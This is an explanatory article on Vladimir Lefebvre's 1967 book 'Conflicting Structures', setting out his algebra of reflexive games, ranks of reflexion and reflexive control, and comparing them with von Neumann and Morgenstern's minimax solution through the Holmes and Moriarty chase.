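# Vladimir Lefebvre's "Conflicting Structures" (1967) and the origins of reflexive games

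## What was "Conflicting Structures", and what problem did it address?

"Conflicting Structures" (*Konfliktuyushchie struktury*, 1967) is a book by the Soviet mathematical psychologist Vladimir Lefebvre (1936–2020) about conflicts in which the parties think about each other. Each side acts on its picture of the situation. That picture may include the opponent's picture, which may in turn include the first side's. Lefebvre called forming such pictures reflexion (he kept the x in his English works), and he called a conflict in which each party chooses by reasoning about the other's picture a reflexive game. He devised an algebra for writing down the nested pictures. He did this work while employed in military research, when Soviet scientists were borrowing game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choice, from the United States.

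### Military research and the Moscow circle

Lefebvre spent his early childhood in Leningrad, where he lived through the German siege, and later moved with his parents to Moscow. He studied physics and mathematics by correspondence at Moscow State University, graduating in 1963, and did research on military cybernetics for the defence establishment (Semenov 2017, *Полифоническая персонология В.А. Лефевра и фундаментальное развитие рефлексивных наук о человеке*).

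Cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and organisms, had military roots in the United States as well. Wartime engineers needed anti-aircraft systems that could predict where an enemy plane would be. According to Rindzevičiūtė's *The future as an intellectual technology in the Soviet Union*, this work led Norbert Wiener, Arturo Rosenblueth and Julian Bigelow to a general account of goal-seeking behaviour in 1943. A goal-seeking system compares its present state with its goal and acts on the difference. Soviet planners later took up cybernetics as a tool for reaching communism, and they borrowed game theory and operations research (the mathematics of running large operations well) from the same American and British sources.

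Lefebvre's other school was a discussion circle that began among Moscow students in 1952–1954 as the Moscow logical circle. It gathered first around the philosopher Aleksandr Zinov'ev and, from 1958, around Georgii Shchedrovitskii, a philosopher who became a well-known management consultant. Rindzevičiūtė lists its topics as Marxism, formal logic, social psychology, information theory and the first versions of the systems approach. Lefebvre took part from the late 1950s to the mid-1960s, so mostly in Shchedrovitskii's time. The circle studied how people organise their thinking, and Lefebvre contributed his own account of how problem-solving methods are built.

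Semenov traces the work on reflexion to the combination of the circle's theory of thinking and the applied work for the military. He was a student of Shchedrovitskii and has some stake in that account, but it is plausible, because the military work involved opponents and the circle was used to treating a person's thinking as something one could diagram.

In the second half of the 1960s Lefebvre gathered an informal group of his own, which included the philosopher Georgii Smolyan, and the Central Economic-Mathematical Institute in Moscow hired him although he had no higher degree. By 1969 he headed a group there, according to the list of contributors in the first volume of *Системные исследования* (1969), a USSR Academy of Sciences yearbook of systems research. In the volume's opening article, Igor Blauberg, Vadim Sadovskii and Erik Yudin counted the analysis of conflicting systems and of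 reflexive control among the established lines of Soviet systems research. This recognition came from friends, as Yudin had worked closely with Lefebvre in the circle, but it appeared in an Academy publication.

Lefebvre defended a dissertation on reflexion in engineering psychology in 1971. He also ran a seminar at the institute and invited Shchedrovitskii, then in official disfavour for signing a protest letter in 1968, to lecture there. Lefebvre emigrated to the United States with his family in 1974.

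### The texts and their editions

The theory appeared in stages over twelve years.

| Year | Text | Author |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 | Paper on the logic of reflexive games | Lefebvre |
| 1967 | "Conflicting Structures", first edition | Lefebvre |
| 1968 | "Algebra of Conflict" | Lefebvre and Smolyan |
| 1969 | "Systems Comparable to the Researcher in Perfection", yearbook article | Lefebvre |
| 1973 | "Conflicting Structures", second edition, revised and updated | Lefebvre |
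| 1977 | "The Structure of Awareness", English version | Lefebvre, translated by Anatol Rapoport |

Bibliographies disagree about who wrote the 1973 edition, and at least one lists Smolyan as co-author. In a tribute for Lefebvre's eightieth birthday, *В.А. Лефевру — 80*, Smolyan (2016) listed both editions of "Conflicting Structures" under Lefebvre's name alone and put his own name only to "Algebra of Conflict". The psychologist Vadim Petrovsky (2013), in his interview with Lefebvre, *Космизм рефлексии Лефевра*, also introduced Smolyan as co-author of a different book, identified in a footnote as "Algebra of Conflict". Smolyan had good reason to claim a share in the better-known work if he had one. The most likely explanation is that someone confused the two titles. The works are similar in subject, but "Algebra of Conflict" is only a booklet, and its second edition, Lefebvre and Smolyan's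 *Алгебра конфликта* (2007), has 72 pages.

Lefebvre revised "Conflicting Structures" for its second Russian edition in 1973, after six more years of work that included the booklet, the yearbook article and the dissertation. A passage in that edition is therefore weak evidence of what he thought in 1967.

The same caution applies to the English book, Lefebvre's *The structure of awareness* (1977, 199 pages). Its original title is *Konfliktuyushchie struktury*, but the catalogue entry does not specify which edition Rapoport translated. The new title shifts the emphasis from conflict to awareness, and the subtitle, "Toward a Symbolic Language of Human Reflexion", presents the algebra as a general notation for thought. Rapoport, who also wrote the foreword, was an American mathematician and a founder of the Society for General Systems Research. He had already contributed an article to the 1969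 yearbook, in which Lefebvre also appeared.

### Objects that are themselves researchers

Lefebvre's article in the USSR Academy of Sciences yearbook, which falls between the two Russian editions, states the problem compactly. He began by attacking his own field, declaring, "The boom in cybernetics is over. The age of criticism has begun." He wrote that more and more researchers thought building a device that behaves like a living organism does not help anyone understand a psyche or an inner world. He argued that cybernetics had no special means of studying intellectual processes and had always tried to reduce them to elementary physical or technical regularities.

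His example came from the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby. A rat lives in a sewer pipe, and someone wants to poison it. The rat distrusts new food, so it takes small portions and bites off a large piece only after several harmless days. Ashby compared rats with short and long memories and found that a long memory puts a rat in more danger. The poisoner can put out harmless bait until a long-memory rat starts taking large bites, then switch to poison. A short-memory rat never learns that the bait is safe, so it keeps taking small portions and survives.

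Lefebvre then asked whether the long-memory rat's position is hopeless. It can escape if it becomes aware of what is going on, and he argued that the concepts of cybernetics stop working at this point. He distinguished two meanings of "becoming aware". In the first, a person broadens their view to take in the hidden workings of some process. In the second, a person builds a mental model that includes themselves as the modeller, their methods of inquiry, and the pictures these methods have produced. Lefebvre extended the second meaning so that the model also includes other people with their own methods and pictures, and those pictures may contain further pictures.

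With this definition he could describe the two states of the contest. At first the rat has a picture of the pipe and the food, and the poisoner has a picture of the same things plus the rat's picture of them. The poisoner gives the rat a particular view of the world and then exploits it. Lefebvre called this kind of steering reflexive control and defined it, in the English wording that Thomas (2004) quotes, as a process by which one enemy "transmits the reasons or bases for making decisions to another". When the rat catches on, its picture grows to include the whole earlier situation, including the poisoner's view. The poisoner still pictures the rat as trusting, so the plan fails.

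The sewer pipe example violates two assumptions that natural scientists can usually make without stating them. The first is that the object of study does not produce the theory about it, and the second is that the theory's existence does not change the object. Astronomers can rely on both, since a planet neither produces their theories about it nor changes its orbit when they compute it. But the poisoner creates the rat's belief that the food is safe, so the rat's theory about its opponent's bait comes from that opponent. And the poisoner's theory of how the rat feeds is correct only until the rat discovers it.

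That formulation is a reconstruction from the example. Lefebvre himself sorted the cases by what the researcher faces. In the simplest case, the researcher faces a reality he regards as inanimate, and so builds a "physics". In a more complex case, the thing under study has its own picture of reality, and the researcher must study both the picture and the reality. Lefebvre's example was a psychiatrist who looks for pathology by adopting the patient's view of the world. The patient may meanwhile have an idea of what the psychiatrist sees, and even of what the psychiatrist thinks the patient sees. Lefebvre thought the most interesting cases were those in which the objects are themselves researchers, which is the point of the article's title. The rat that has caught on has surpassed the poisoner who studies it, in the limited sense that its picture contains the poisoner's picture but the poisoner's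 doesn't contain the rat's.

Cybernetics may have been able to deal with this problem, at least in part. The anti-aircraft predictor also faced a thinking opponent, because a pilot who knows how the gun extrapolates a flight path can turn at the right moment. An engineer can respond by building a predictor that allows for the turn, but that machine would have no general way to handle a pilot who anticipates the new design. Lefebvre's complaint is strongest against theories that describe an opponent by behaviour alone. *The Algebra of Cosmic Intelligence* (Miroshnichenko, 2022) draws a stronger conclusion, that the objects Lefebvre studied proved too complex for behavioural modelling and prediction. The rat example does not establish this, because a rat that has caught on may be quite predictable to anyone who knows that it has.

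Lefebvre later described the change as part of a wider one. In *Second Order Cybernetics in the Soviet Union and the West* (1986), he wrote that in the early 1960s the investigator had suddenly become an object of investigation, independently in both places. He was a participant, so his account isn't neutral, but the yearbook article supports part of what he wrote about the Soviet side. In that article he conceded that his description of the rat and its pipe was another observer's picture, and that he could have added a symbol for himself.

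### The vocabulary of game theory

By the 1960s, game theory already provided a mathematics of conflict. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had set it out in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). The sewer pipe example illustrates its basic terms.

A player is a party that makes choices, here the rat or the poisoner. A strategy is a plan that settles in advance what a player will do in every situation that may arise. The rat's strategy might be to always nibble, or to nibble for five days and then eat freely if no harm has come of it. The poisoner might put out poison on the first day, or harmless bait for five days and poison on the sixth. Once both players have fixed their strategies, the outcome follows. A payoff is a number that measures how good the outcome is for one player. If the rat's payoff is 1 for survival and −1 for death, and the poisoner's payoffs are the reverse,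 the two payoffs add up to zero in every outcome. A game like this, in which one player's gain is exactly the other's loss, is called zero-sum.

The rat and the poisoner each have two strategies, which makes four pairings. If a nibble of poison makes the rat ill without killing it, the rat dies in only one pairing, when it grows bold after five days and the poisoner has waited. "Always nibble" is safe against both of the poisoner's plans, so the short-memory rat survives without understanding anything, which shows that awareness is not the only defence. Always nibbling does mean losing meals, which these payoffs leave out. A rat that understands the poisoner's plan could eat its fill on the harmless days and stop in time. To describe that rat, Lefebvre needed a way to record what the rat thinks the poisoner is doing.

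### From little men to formulas

In the interview with Petrovsky, Lefebvre recalled that he first represented a person by drawing a little man. Inside the man's head he drew a second little man, which stood for the person's unconscious image of himself. Inside the second man's head he drew a third, which stood for the conscious image. In this scheme, awareness means seeing oneself as someone who sees himself. Lefebvre then replaced the drawings with algebraic formulas, in which mathematical operators represented awareness.

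Lefebvre explained the ambition behind both by comparing physics with psychology. A physicist who is asked what acceleration is will say that it is the slope of the graph of velocity, without trying to imagine the sensation of speeding up, because physics has an abstract model of motion. A psychologist who is asked what guilt is will say something like "a negative experience of one's own action", which only explains the meaning of the word. Psychology had no comparable model, and Lefebvre wanted to supply one. He was speaking more than four decades after the first papers and summarising his whole career in a few sentences, so the interview is better evidence for the order of the steps than for their dates. He also admitted that, even after he had given the variables numerical values to represent the intensity of feelings, he could use the model to talk about the inner world but not to predict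 anything, and that the connection with behaviour came later.

The yearbook article gives a more specific reason for preferring formulas. One drawing of heads within heads can show that the rat is deceived, and a second can show that it no longer is, but the step between them has to be described in words such as "guessed" or "became aware", which Lefebvre considered too vague to reason with. In the algebra, he could define becoming aware as an operation that turns the formula for the first state into the formula for the second, much as integration in calculus turns one polynomial into another.

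## How does the algebra represent what each party thinks of the other?

The algebra represents a conflict as a sum. One term stands for the actual situation, and each other term stands for a party's picture of something. Using the algebra only requires multiplying out brackets, but two of its rules differ from those of school algebra, and all its rules are based on assumptions about how people picture one another.

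### Terms and rules

T stands for the arena, the actual situation of the conflict, and small letters stand for the parties. Tx is X's picture of the arena, and Txy is Y's picture of X's picture of the arena. The last letter names the party who holds the picture. If X is the rat in the sewer pipe and Y is the poisoner, then T is the pipe and any food in it, Tx is the rat's idea of the pipe and the food, and Txy is the poisoner's idea of the rat's idea.

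Authors differ on the order of the letters. Rastorguev's *Алгебра информационного противоборства*, which adapts the algebra to information warfare, puts the holder first, so its yxT is the same picture as Txy. A reader who misses this when moving between texts will confuse the observer with the observed.

A plus sign means "and also", so the sum T + Tx describes an arena and X's picture of it. Such a sum is a reflexive polynomial, a list of the arena and every picture the parties hold. Listing the same picture twice adds nothing, so Tx + Tx equals Tx, not 2Tx as in school algebra. Truth values add the same way, with 1 + 1 equal to 1. In *Introreflective analysis*, Lefebvre (1977) later used polynomials whose coefficients are Boolean functions, which take only the values 0 and 1.

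Multiplying an expression by a party's letter means that the party forms a picture of what the expression describes. Multiplication distributes over addition, so (T + Tx)y equals Ty + Txy. This means that a party who pictures a situation pictures every part of it. That is a strong assumption, because people often study the ground carefully and forget that the opponent is studying it too. Someone could describe such a lapse by writing Ty alone, but would have to leave out Txy manually.

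The order of multiplication matters, unlike in school algebra. Txy is the poisoner's idea of what the rat thinks, Tyx is the rat's idea of what the poisoner thinks, and either can exist without the other.

These rules let Lefebvre represent X becoming aware of a situation by multiplying the whole polynomial by the awareness operator (1 + x). The 1 keeps everything that was already there, and the x adds X's picture of it. Operators of this kind remove nothing, so they cannot represent forgetting. Rastorguev needed a separate operation, subtraction, to take things out of a situation.

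### Taking turns

Suppose that X becomes aware of the arena and Y then becomes aware of the result:

T(1 + x)(1 + y) = T + Tx + Ty + Txy

One finds what a party has in mind by collecting the terms that end in its letter and removing that letter. X holds only Tx, so X has only the arena in mind. Y holds Ty and Txy, so Y has in mind the arena and X's picture of it. Y therefore sees what X is thinking without X suspecting it. The sewer pipe example has this structure while the rat still trusts the bait.

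Y can also practise reflexive control from this position. In a footnote on Lefebvre's idea, Rastorguev writes such control as a conversion of Txy into Tx, in the letter order used above. The poisoner's idea of how the rat ought to see the food becomes the rat's own view.

When the rat catches on, another factor (1 + x) multiplies the polynomial. Multiplying out gives eight products, but Tx appears twice, which leaves seven distinct terms:

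T + Tx + Ty + Txy + Txx + Tyx + Txyx

| Term | In words | In the sewer pipe |
|---|---|---|
| T | The arena | The pipe and the food |
| Tx | X's picture of the arena | What the rat thinks of the food |
| Ty | Y's picture of the arena | What the poisoner knows of the food |
| Txy | Y's picture of X's picture | The poisoner's idea that the rat trusts the food |
| Txx | X's picture of X's own picture | The rat's awareness of how it has been seeing the food |
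| Tyx | X's picture of Y's picture | The rat's idea of what the poisoner knows of the food |
| Txyx | X's picture of Y's picture of X's picture | The rat's idea that the poisoner takes it for trusting |

X now holds four pictures, which together copy the entire earlier situation. Y still holds two, and thinks X has only a view of the arena. The term Txyx represents the knowledge that saves the rat, because a rat that knows the poisoner thinks it is trusting can work out when the poison will come.

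Txx is a different kind of term because it involves no opponent. Lefebvre and Adams-Webber, in *Functions of Fast Reflexion in Bipolar Choice*, describe the traditional idea of reflexion as the conscious construction of images of oneself as well as of others, and the algebra treats both kinds of image alike. In some conflicts the self-image makes no difference. In an example from Rastorguev, a saboteur reaches a computer through two people with access to it. Rastorguev stipulates that when either of these two people pictures an earlier picture of their own, the result is just the earlier picture. This extra rule reduces Txx to Tx, and the seven terms to six.

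The rank of reflexion measures how many levels deep a party models the other. A party who models only the arena has rank 0, a party who models an opponent of rank 0 has rank 1, and so on. In the polynomial, a party's rank is the largest number of letter changes within any term that ends in that party's letter. In Txyx the letter changes twice, from x to y and back, which gives X rank 2. In Txx it never changes, so self-awareness alone does not raise the rank.

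| Turn | Who becomes aware | Distinct terms | Deepest new picture | X's rank | Y's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | 2 | Tx | 0 | no picture yet |
| 2 | Y | 4 | Txy | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | X | 7 | Txyx | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | Y | 12 | Txyxy | 2 | 3 |

After any turn from the second on, the list contains the arena, a copy of the whole previous list (held by the party who has just moved) and a copy of the list before that (held by the other party, from its own last turn). Whoever moves last is therefore one rank ahead. The number of terms follows the same rule, so four turns give 1 + 7 + 4 = 12 terms, and a fifth would give 1 + 12 + 7 = 20.

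Ranks from different texts may not be comparable. Counting every letter after T, including the holder's own, would raise each rank in the table by one. *Mathematical Models of Informational and Strategic Reflexion* (Novikov and Chkhartishvili, 2014) also gives rank 1 to an agent who predicts the others and rank 2 to one who knows that there are agents of rank 1, but its agents predict others' decisions in a setting where everyone already knows the facts. The ranks in the table count pictures of pictures, whether or not anyone predicts a decision.

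### Becoming aware at the same time

Opponents don't always wait for each other. If X and Y both become aware of the arena at once, the operator is (1 + x + y) and the result is T + Tx + Ty. It lacks the term Txy, because Y could not picture a view that X was only then forming. A second round gives nine products, of which seven are distinct:

T(1 + x + y)² = T + Tx + Ty + Txx + Txy + Tyx + Tyy

Each party now sees that the other has a view of the arena, but neither sees that the other has noticed its view, so both have rank 1.

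After n rounds, the polynomial contains every string of up to n letters x and y. One string has no letters (the arena itself), two have one letter, four have two, and so on, for a total of 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ = 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1 terms. Three rounds give 15 terms and four give 31. Both parties have rank n − 1, and each always pictures the other as it was one round earlier.

The comparison with taking turns depends on what counts as a step. Two simultaneous rounds contain four acts of awareness, two by each party, and produce seven terms with both parties at rank 1. The same four acts taken in turn produce twelve terms and ranks of 2 and 3. Taking turns leads to higher ranks because each party responds to a picture that the other has already finished. The order also matters, since (1 + x)(1 + y) produces Txy, while (1 + y)(1 + x) produces Tyx and leaves X with the advantage.

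### A party who always sees what the other sees

Operators need not treat the parties equally. Under (1 + x + xy), X becomes aware of the situation and Y becomes aware of whatever X has just pictured:

T(1 + x + xy) = T + Tx + Txy

Y has no view of the arena except through X, because the term Ty is missing. Applying the operator again gives

T + Tx + Txx + Txyx + Txy + Txxy + Txyxy

In this polynomial, X realizes that Y sees X's picture, a realization represented by the term Txyx. But for each of X's pictures (Tx, Txx and Txyx), the polynomial also contains the same picture with a y attached, which means that Y sees it too, including X's realization. However many times the operator is applied, Y's rank stays one above X's.

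This second polynomial has seven terms, as many as two rounds of equal awareness produce, and the two operators also give equal numbers of terms in every later round. To tell who has the advantage, one therefore has to look at which letters the terms end in, not at how many terms there are.

Swapping the last two letters of (1 + x + xy) gives the operator (1 + x + yx), which produces T + Tx + Tyx. Here X believes that Y has a picture of the arena, but Y has none, because there is no term Ty. Under (1 + x + xy), Y really does have a picture of what X thinks. Rastorguev's article also contains the operator (1 + x + xy), but he writes the holder's letter first, so it means what (1 + x + yx) means here.

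He applies it to an experiment from the 1973 edition of "Conflicting Structures". A dot starts at the centre of a maze on a screen, and a person tells it which way to go. Following a fixed schedule, a hidden device makes the dot obey five commands, do the opposite of the next six, obey two, do the opposite of four and so on. The device receives no feedback and has no record of where the dot has been. The person has to keep the dot in the maze for at least 25 moves. According to Rastorguev, Lefebvre showed that people do not lose if they give random commands without looking at the screen, but usually lose if they try to understand what is going on.

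According to Rastorguev, the person first concludes that the dot obeys, then that it has stopped obeying, and finally that it knows what the person intends. In the algebra, the person comes to hold Tyx although Ty does not exist. Rastorguev doesn't report how many people took part or how often they lost, so the experiment is better as an illustration than as evidence about human thinking. Reflexion saves the rat, which credits its opponent with a plan, but the experiment shows that it can also do harm, because the person at the screen loses by crediting a mere timetable with a plan.

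### What the formulas leave out

The absence of Ty reveals the person's mistake only because whoever wrote the polynomial knew how the device worked. The algebra contains no test of whether a picture is accurate. It cannot show that one party is wrong about what another believes, although it can show that one party underestimates how deeply another reasons, as when the poisoner thinks the rat holds only Tx and the rat holds four pictures. The rat's picture of the food is Tx whether the rat believes the food is safe or suspects poison. Because a repeated term counts only once, the rat's old and new opinions merge into one term. The poisoner's Txy then remains on the list as a picture of Tx, although it depicts an opinion the rat has given up.

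The formulas also don't represent degrees of belief. A poisoner who is almost certain that the rat is trusting and one who is only guessing both hold Txy. The difference would matter in a real contest, since the second poisoner might well wait another week. Later theories of beliefs about beliefs often use probabilities to represent how certain each party is.

The algebra also leaves out time. A factor such as (1 + x) has a place in the sequence but no duration, whereas Rastorguev makes duration decisive in another example. A carrier can take any of several routes to a town, and an opponent planning an ambush wants to influence the choice. The opponent spreads a rumour, either that competitors have already sent the same goods or that fuel is about to become scarce and expensive. A carrier who believes the rumour will choose the route that is best on that assumption, where the ambush is waiting.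 A carrier who also considers that the opponent may have made it up can take the second-best route as a precaution. Rastorguev advises the opponent to spread the rumour about competitors, because it calls for an immediate reaction and leaves the carrier no time to consider this. Lefebvre and Adams-Webber later argued that people also have a kind of reflexion that runs automatically in a millisecond or two, which would make time pressure a less serious obstacle for some choices, though it is unlikely to help a carrier work out an opponent's plan to spread false news.

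The largest gap in the algebra is that it doesn't represent how a party decides what to do. The polynomial records that the carrier has a picture of the opponent's intention, but it doesn't imply that the carrier will take the second-best route. Rastorguev supplied that decision himself. A carrier with the same pictures might reason that the opponent expects the precaution, and stay on the best route. Novikov and Chkhartishvili distinguish informational reflexion, which is thinking about what the others know, from strategic reflexion, which is thinking about how they will decide. Lefebvre's terms record the informational kind. Novikov and Chkhartishvili describe his publications on reflexive games as qualitative discussions that offer no general concept of a solution, meaning a way to determine what the parties will do.

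Lefebvre's later work did include a rule for action. Lefebvre (1998), in *Sketch of Reflexive Game Theory*, presented a theory meant to predict people's actual choices. Anisimova (2004), in *Нелинейные модели теории рефлексивного управления*, sets out the simplest version of his model of moral choice, in which a person faces a good option and a bad one. The person is ready to choose the good option if the present situation pushes them toward it, or if they had not expected such a push and believe that the future will be good. Anisimova writes this as a formula in which the letters stand for truth values and the plus sign means "or". Unlike a reflexive polynomial, the formula contains a rule connecting the person's circumstances and expectations to what they do, so it yields a choice.

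## How did reflexive games differ from von Neumann and Morgenstern's game theory?

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory includes a rule for choosing, which the reflexive polynomial lacks. Their rule works even if a player has no idea what the opponent is thinking. Lefebvre wanted to work out what the opponent was thinking and, where possible, to change it.

### Holmes and Moriarty

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took an example from Arthur Conan Doyle's story "The Final Problem". Sherlock Holmes leaves London on a train for Dover, where he can board a boat to the Continent. Professor Moriarty, who wants to kill him, can follow by special train. Holmes's train stops once on the way, at Canterbury. Each man must choose whether to get off at Canterbury or Dover without knowing the other's choice.

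Moriarty's payoff is 100 if both men get out at the same stop. If Holmes reaches Dover alone, he escapes abroad and Moriarty gets −50. If Holmes gets out alone at Canterbury, he is alive but still in England, which counts as a draw and gives Moriarty 0. The game is zero-sum, so Holmes's payoffs are the same numbers with the signs reversed.

| Moriarty's payoff | Holmes at Dover | Holmes at Canterbury |
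|---|---|---|
| Moriarty at Dover | 100 | 0 |
| Moriarty at Canterbury | −50 | 100 |

When each man looks for the best stop, no pair of fixed choices is stable, because one of them always has a reason to switch. If Moriarty expects Holmes to go to Dover, he should go there too. If Holmes expects that, he should get out at Canterbury. If Moriarty expects that, he should also get out at Canterbury, and then Holmes should stay on to Dover, which returns them to the first step.

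Von Neumann and Morgenstern ended it with a mixed strategy, in which a player sets the probabilities and lets chance make the choice. Suppose Moriarty goes to Dover with probability p. If Holmes goes to Dover, Moriarty averages 100p − 50(1 − p), which is 150p − 50. If Holmes gets out at Canterbury, Moriarty averages 100 − 100p. Raising p improves the first figure and worsens the second, so Moriarty's worse result is as good as possible when the two are equal:

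150p − 50 = 100 − 100p, so p = 3/5

Moriarty then averages 40 whatever Holmes does. If Holmes goes to Dover with probability q, Moriarty averages 100q at Dover and 100 − 150q at Canterbury. Both equal 40 when q = 2/5. Moriarty can therefore guarantee himself an average of 40, and Holmes can prevent him from averaging more. This number is the value of the game, and each man's mix is his minimax strategy, the choice that makes his worst average result as good as possible. With these mixes, the two men meet 48% of the time.

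The solution stops the regress by making the opponent's thoughts irrelevant. Holmes could learn Moriarty's probabilities and gain nothing, because he still wouldn't know which option Moriarty would pick at random. Von Neumann had proved in 1928 that every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies has such a solution.

### The same chase by rank

Lefebvre's notion of rank gives a different analysis of the same journey, illustrated here with an example that is not his own. A Holmes of rank 0 considers only the arena and goes to Dover, because the boats leave from there. A Moriarty of rank 1 foresees this and goes to Dover too. A Holmes of rank 2 foresees Moriarty's choice and gets out at Canterbury, and a Moriarty of rank 3 foresees that and does the same. A Holmes of rank 4 therefore stays on to Dover, and the cycle repeats.

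| Moriarty's payoff | Holmes, rank 0 (Dover) | Holmes, rank 2 (Canterbury) | Holmes, rank 4 (Dover) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moriarty, rank 1 (Dover) | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Moriarty, rank 3 (Canterbury) | −50 | 100 | −50 |

Whoever is exactly one rank ahead gets what he wants. In Conan Doyle's story, Holmes gets out at Canterbury and watches Moriarty's train go past, as if he had rank 2 and Moriarty rank 1. A lead of three ranks always fails. A Holmes of rank 4 outthinks a Moriarty of rank 1 so thoroughly that he meets him on the platform at Dover. (A lead of five works again, because the choices repeat every four ranks.)

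This conflicts with a simpler rule, that the side with the higher rank has the advantage. In *The Soviet Theory of Reflexive Control in Historical and Psychocultural Perspective*, a study from the US Naval Postgraduate School, Chotikul (1986) attributed the simpler rule to Soviet thinking. When she questioned Lefebvre, he put American society at rank 0 and Soviet society at rank 1, a lead of one, which fits either rule. For larger leads, the simpler rule holds only if the deeper thinker also knows how deeply the opponent reasons and can reason just one step further. *Recurrent and multi-layer neural networks playing Even-Odd* (2020) states the stricter condition, that the winner's rank must be exactly one higher than the opponent's.

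Schumann (2018), in *Reflexive Games in Management*, describes a similar chase. A monster pursues a person who can run into a twisting cave or a straight one, and the person survives by picking the cave that the monster doesn't. The person wins when one level above the monster, and the monster wins when their levels are equal. The monster's win still fits the one-rank rule because, in Schumann's numbering, a monster of level 2 responds to a person of level 2 and so is already a step ahead.

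Schumann adds that a person who doesn't know the monster's level cannot choose a cave, and will stand in front of the caves until the monster arrives. He also writes that there is no Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only their own) when the person is one level ahead. This is true only for fixed choices. A person who tosses a coin has an even chance of survival against a monster of any level, and if the monster also tosses a coin, the two strategies form an equilibrium.

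### What the guarantee costs

A player who tosses a coin gives up the chance to exploit an opponent's predictable choices. In a story by Edgar Allan Poe that Schumann quotes, an eight-year-old boy wins all the marbles in his school by guessing whether other boys are holding an even or an odd number. He first judges how clever each opponent is. A simpleton who held an even number last time will switch to odd. A slightly cleverer boy will think of switching, decide that this is too obvious, and stay with even. A boy who guessed by tossing a coin would only break even on average against either of them.

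Moriarty faces the same trade-off. If Holmes is certain to go to Dover, Moriarty gets 100 by going there, while his minimax mix averages 40. If Holmes goes to Dover with probability q, going there averages 100q for Moriarty, which beats 40 whenever q is above 2/5. But once Moriarty acts on his guess he has no guarantee, and a Holmes who has anticipated him will leave him with 0. Reflexive reasoning can therefore earn a player more than minimax if he can predict his opponent's choice, but it gains him nothing if the opponent randomises correctly.

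### Lefebvre's case against guaranteed results

Chotikul's study describes how Lefebvre moved away from game theory. In the early 1960s he worked at the First Computer Center of the Ministry of Defence, in a unit that developed algorithms for automation. His colleagues were using game-theoretic methods to improve decisions. In 1963 he instead proposed a modelling system with three parts: one to simulate his own side's decisions, one to simulate the adversary's, and one to decide.

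Critics objected that a decision must follow the principle of guaranteed results and must not depend on what the adversary decides. This is the reasoning behind minimax. Lefebvre responded with the idea of reflexive control. An adversary bases his decision on information about the arena, his own troops and the opposing troops. His opponent can therefore influence that information so that he chooses what looks optimal to him but is actually optimal for the opponent. This account comes from Chotikul, who wrote more than twenty years later and relied partly on interviews with émigrés, so it is probably kinder to Lefebvre than his critics would have been.

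Still, the argument is sound, as the train journey shows. Suppose Holmes plants a newspaper report that the Channel boats are not sailing. Moriarty now thinks that Holmes alone at Dover would be no worse for him than Holmes alone at Canterbury, so he replaces −50 with 0. His minimax strategy in the game he believes he is playing is to choose each stop with probability 1/2. But the boats are sailing, and Holmes goes to Dover. Moriarty averages 100 × 1/2 − 50 × 1/2 = 25, instead of the 40 that minimax would guarantee him in the real game. He randomised correctly for the game he believed he was playing, but minimax protects a player from being outguessed only if he knows the real payoffs.

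Lefebvre's follower Vladimir Lepsky goes further in *Рефлексивность в управлении социальными системами* (2021), arguing that a player who looks for the best of the worst results ignores the opponent's reflexion, concedes that the opponent is better at it, and avoids an intellectual contest. The first charge is true, but the rule is designed to ignore reflexion. The second is only partly fair. A minimax player plans as if the opponent might discover the plan, but in the train game this caution doesn't worsen the player's result against an opponent who also plays well. Lepsky also blames the neglect of reflexion for a crisis in game theory and operations research in the 1970s and 1980s, most visible in decisions on international relations, military planning and economic problems. He doesn't compare decisions made with and without reflexive methods, which he would need to do to support this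 claim.

In a 1998 paper for a workshop at Los Alamos, Lefebvre wrote that, unlike classical game theory, his theory was meant to predict the choices people really make, not to find optimal ones. This contrast differs from the one in Chotikul's account of 1963, where the adversary does optimise, but with bad information. In the interview with Petrovsky, Lefebvre said that he and the experimenter Federico Sanabria had stopped assuming optimisation even for pigeons and rats. Most researchers had supposed that the animals try to get as many rewards as possible. Lefebvre said that without this assumption, their model agreed well with the experiments.

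The later position challenges minimax less than the earlier one does. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's solution specifies what a player should do to guarantee a minimum expected payoff, so a finding that people play differently does not refute it. Such a finding could still help a player who hopes to outguess them.

### Acting on the opponent's picture

Reflexive control is therefore a move that targets the opponent's picture of the conflict. A game theorist can list the poisoner's plan in the sewer pipe as one strategy and assign it a payoff. Lefebvre also explains that the plan works because the harmless bait gives the rat a reason to trust the food.

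Chotikul lists ten methods from Lefebvre's work. The first is to pass on false information about the situation, as the poisoner does. Others give the opponent a goal, a doctrine (a habitual way of solving problems) or a ready-made decision. Smolyan later used the example of Brer Rabbit, who begs the fox to do anything but throw him into the briar patch. The fox wants to hurt him, so he throws him there, and the rabbit escapes. The plea misleads the fox about which outcome the rabbit fears most. De Goeij describes the general idea in game-theoretic terms in *Reflexive Control* (2023), writing that decision-makers can use reflexive control to change how the other side perceives utilities, the values that payoffs measure.

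The target of reflexive control can turn the method against its user. Lepsky describes double reflexive control, in which the target detects the attempt, leads the opponent to believe it has succeeded, and then exploits the opponent's confidence. A rat could do this by eating the harmless bait greedily for five days and leaving on the sixth.

There is little evidence that Lefebvre's ideas worked in early trials. Chotikul writes that experiments proved their value, but she describes no design and gives no numbers. She reports one specific finding, that reflexive control can succeed without feedback on how the opponent responds. This fits Lefebvre's maze experiment, in which the hidden device also received no feedback. The same experiment also supports von Neumann and Morgenstern, because giving random commands protected people from losing to the device, just as a mixed strategy protects Holmes.

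### The missing payoffs

The main technical objection, made by Novikov (2026) in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, a survey of the mathematics of designing rules for self-interested participants, is that Lefebvre's early models were algebraic and qualitative, with no payoff functions or equilibrium. Economic game theorists almost never cite them. Lefebvre's 1967 definition of reflexion, which Lepsky quotes, supports this objection. It describes reflexion as the ability of some systems to build models of themselves and see themselves doing so, but doesn't mention what a system wants or how it chooses.

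The replay of the train journey has the same gap, and it works only because it borrows von Neumann and Morgenstern's payoffs. If Holmes wanted to arrest Moriarty, he would go to Dover with the same pictures in mind. The algebra also doesn't determine where the two men stop reasoning, so it cannot predict which column of the table they will reach. Lefebvre's 1963 proposal included a decision-making unit that was meant to contain the missing rule, but Chotikul's account does not give the rule.

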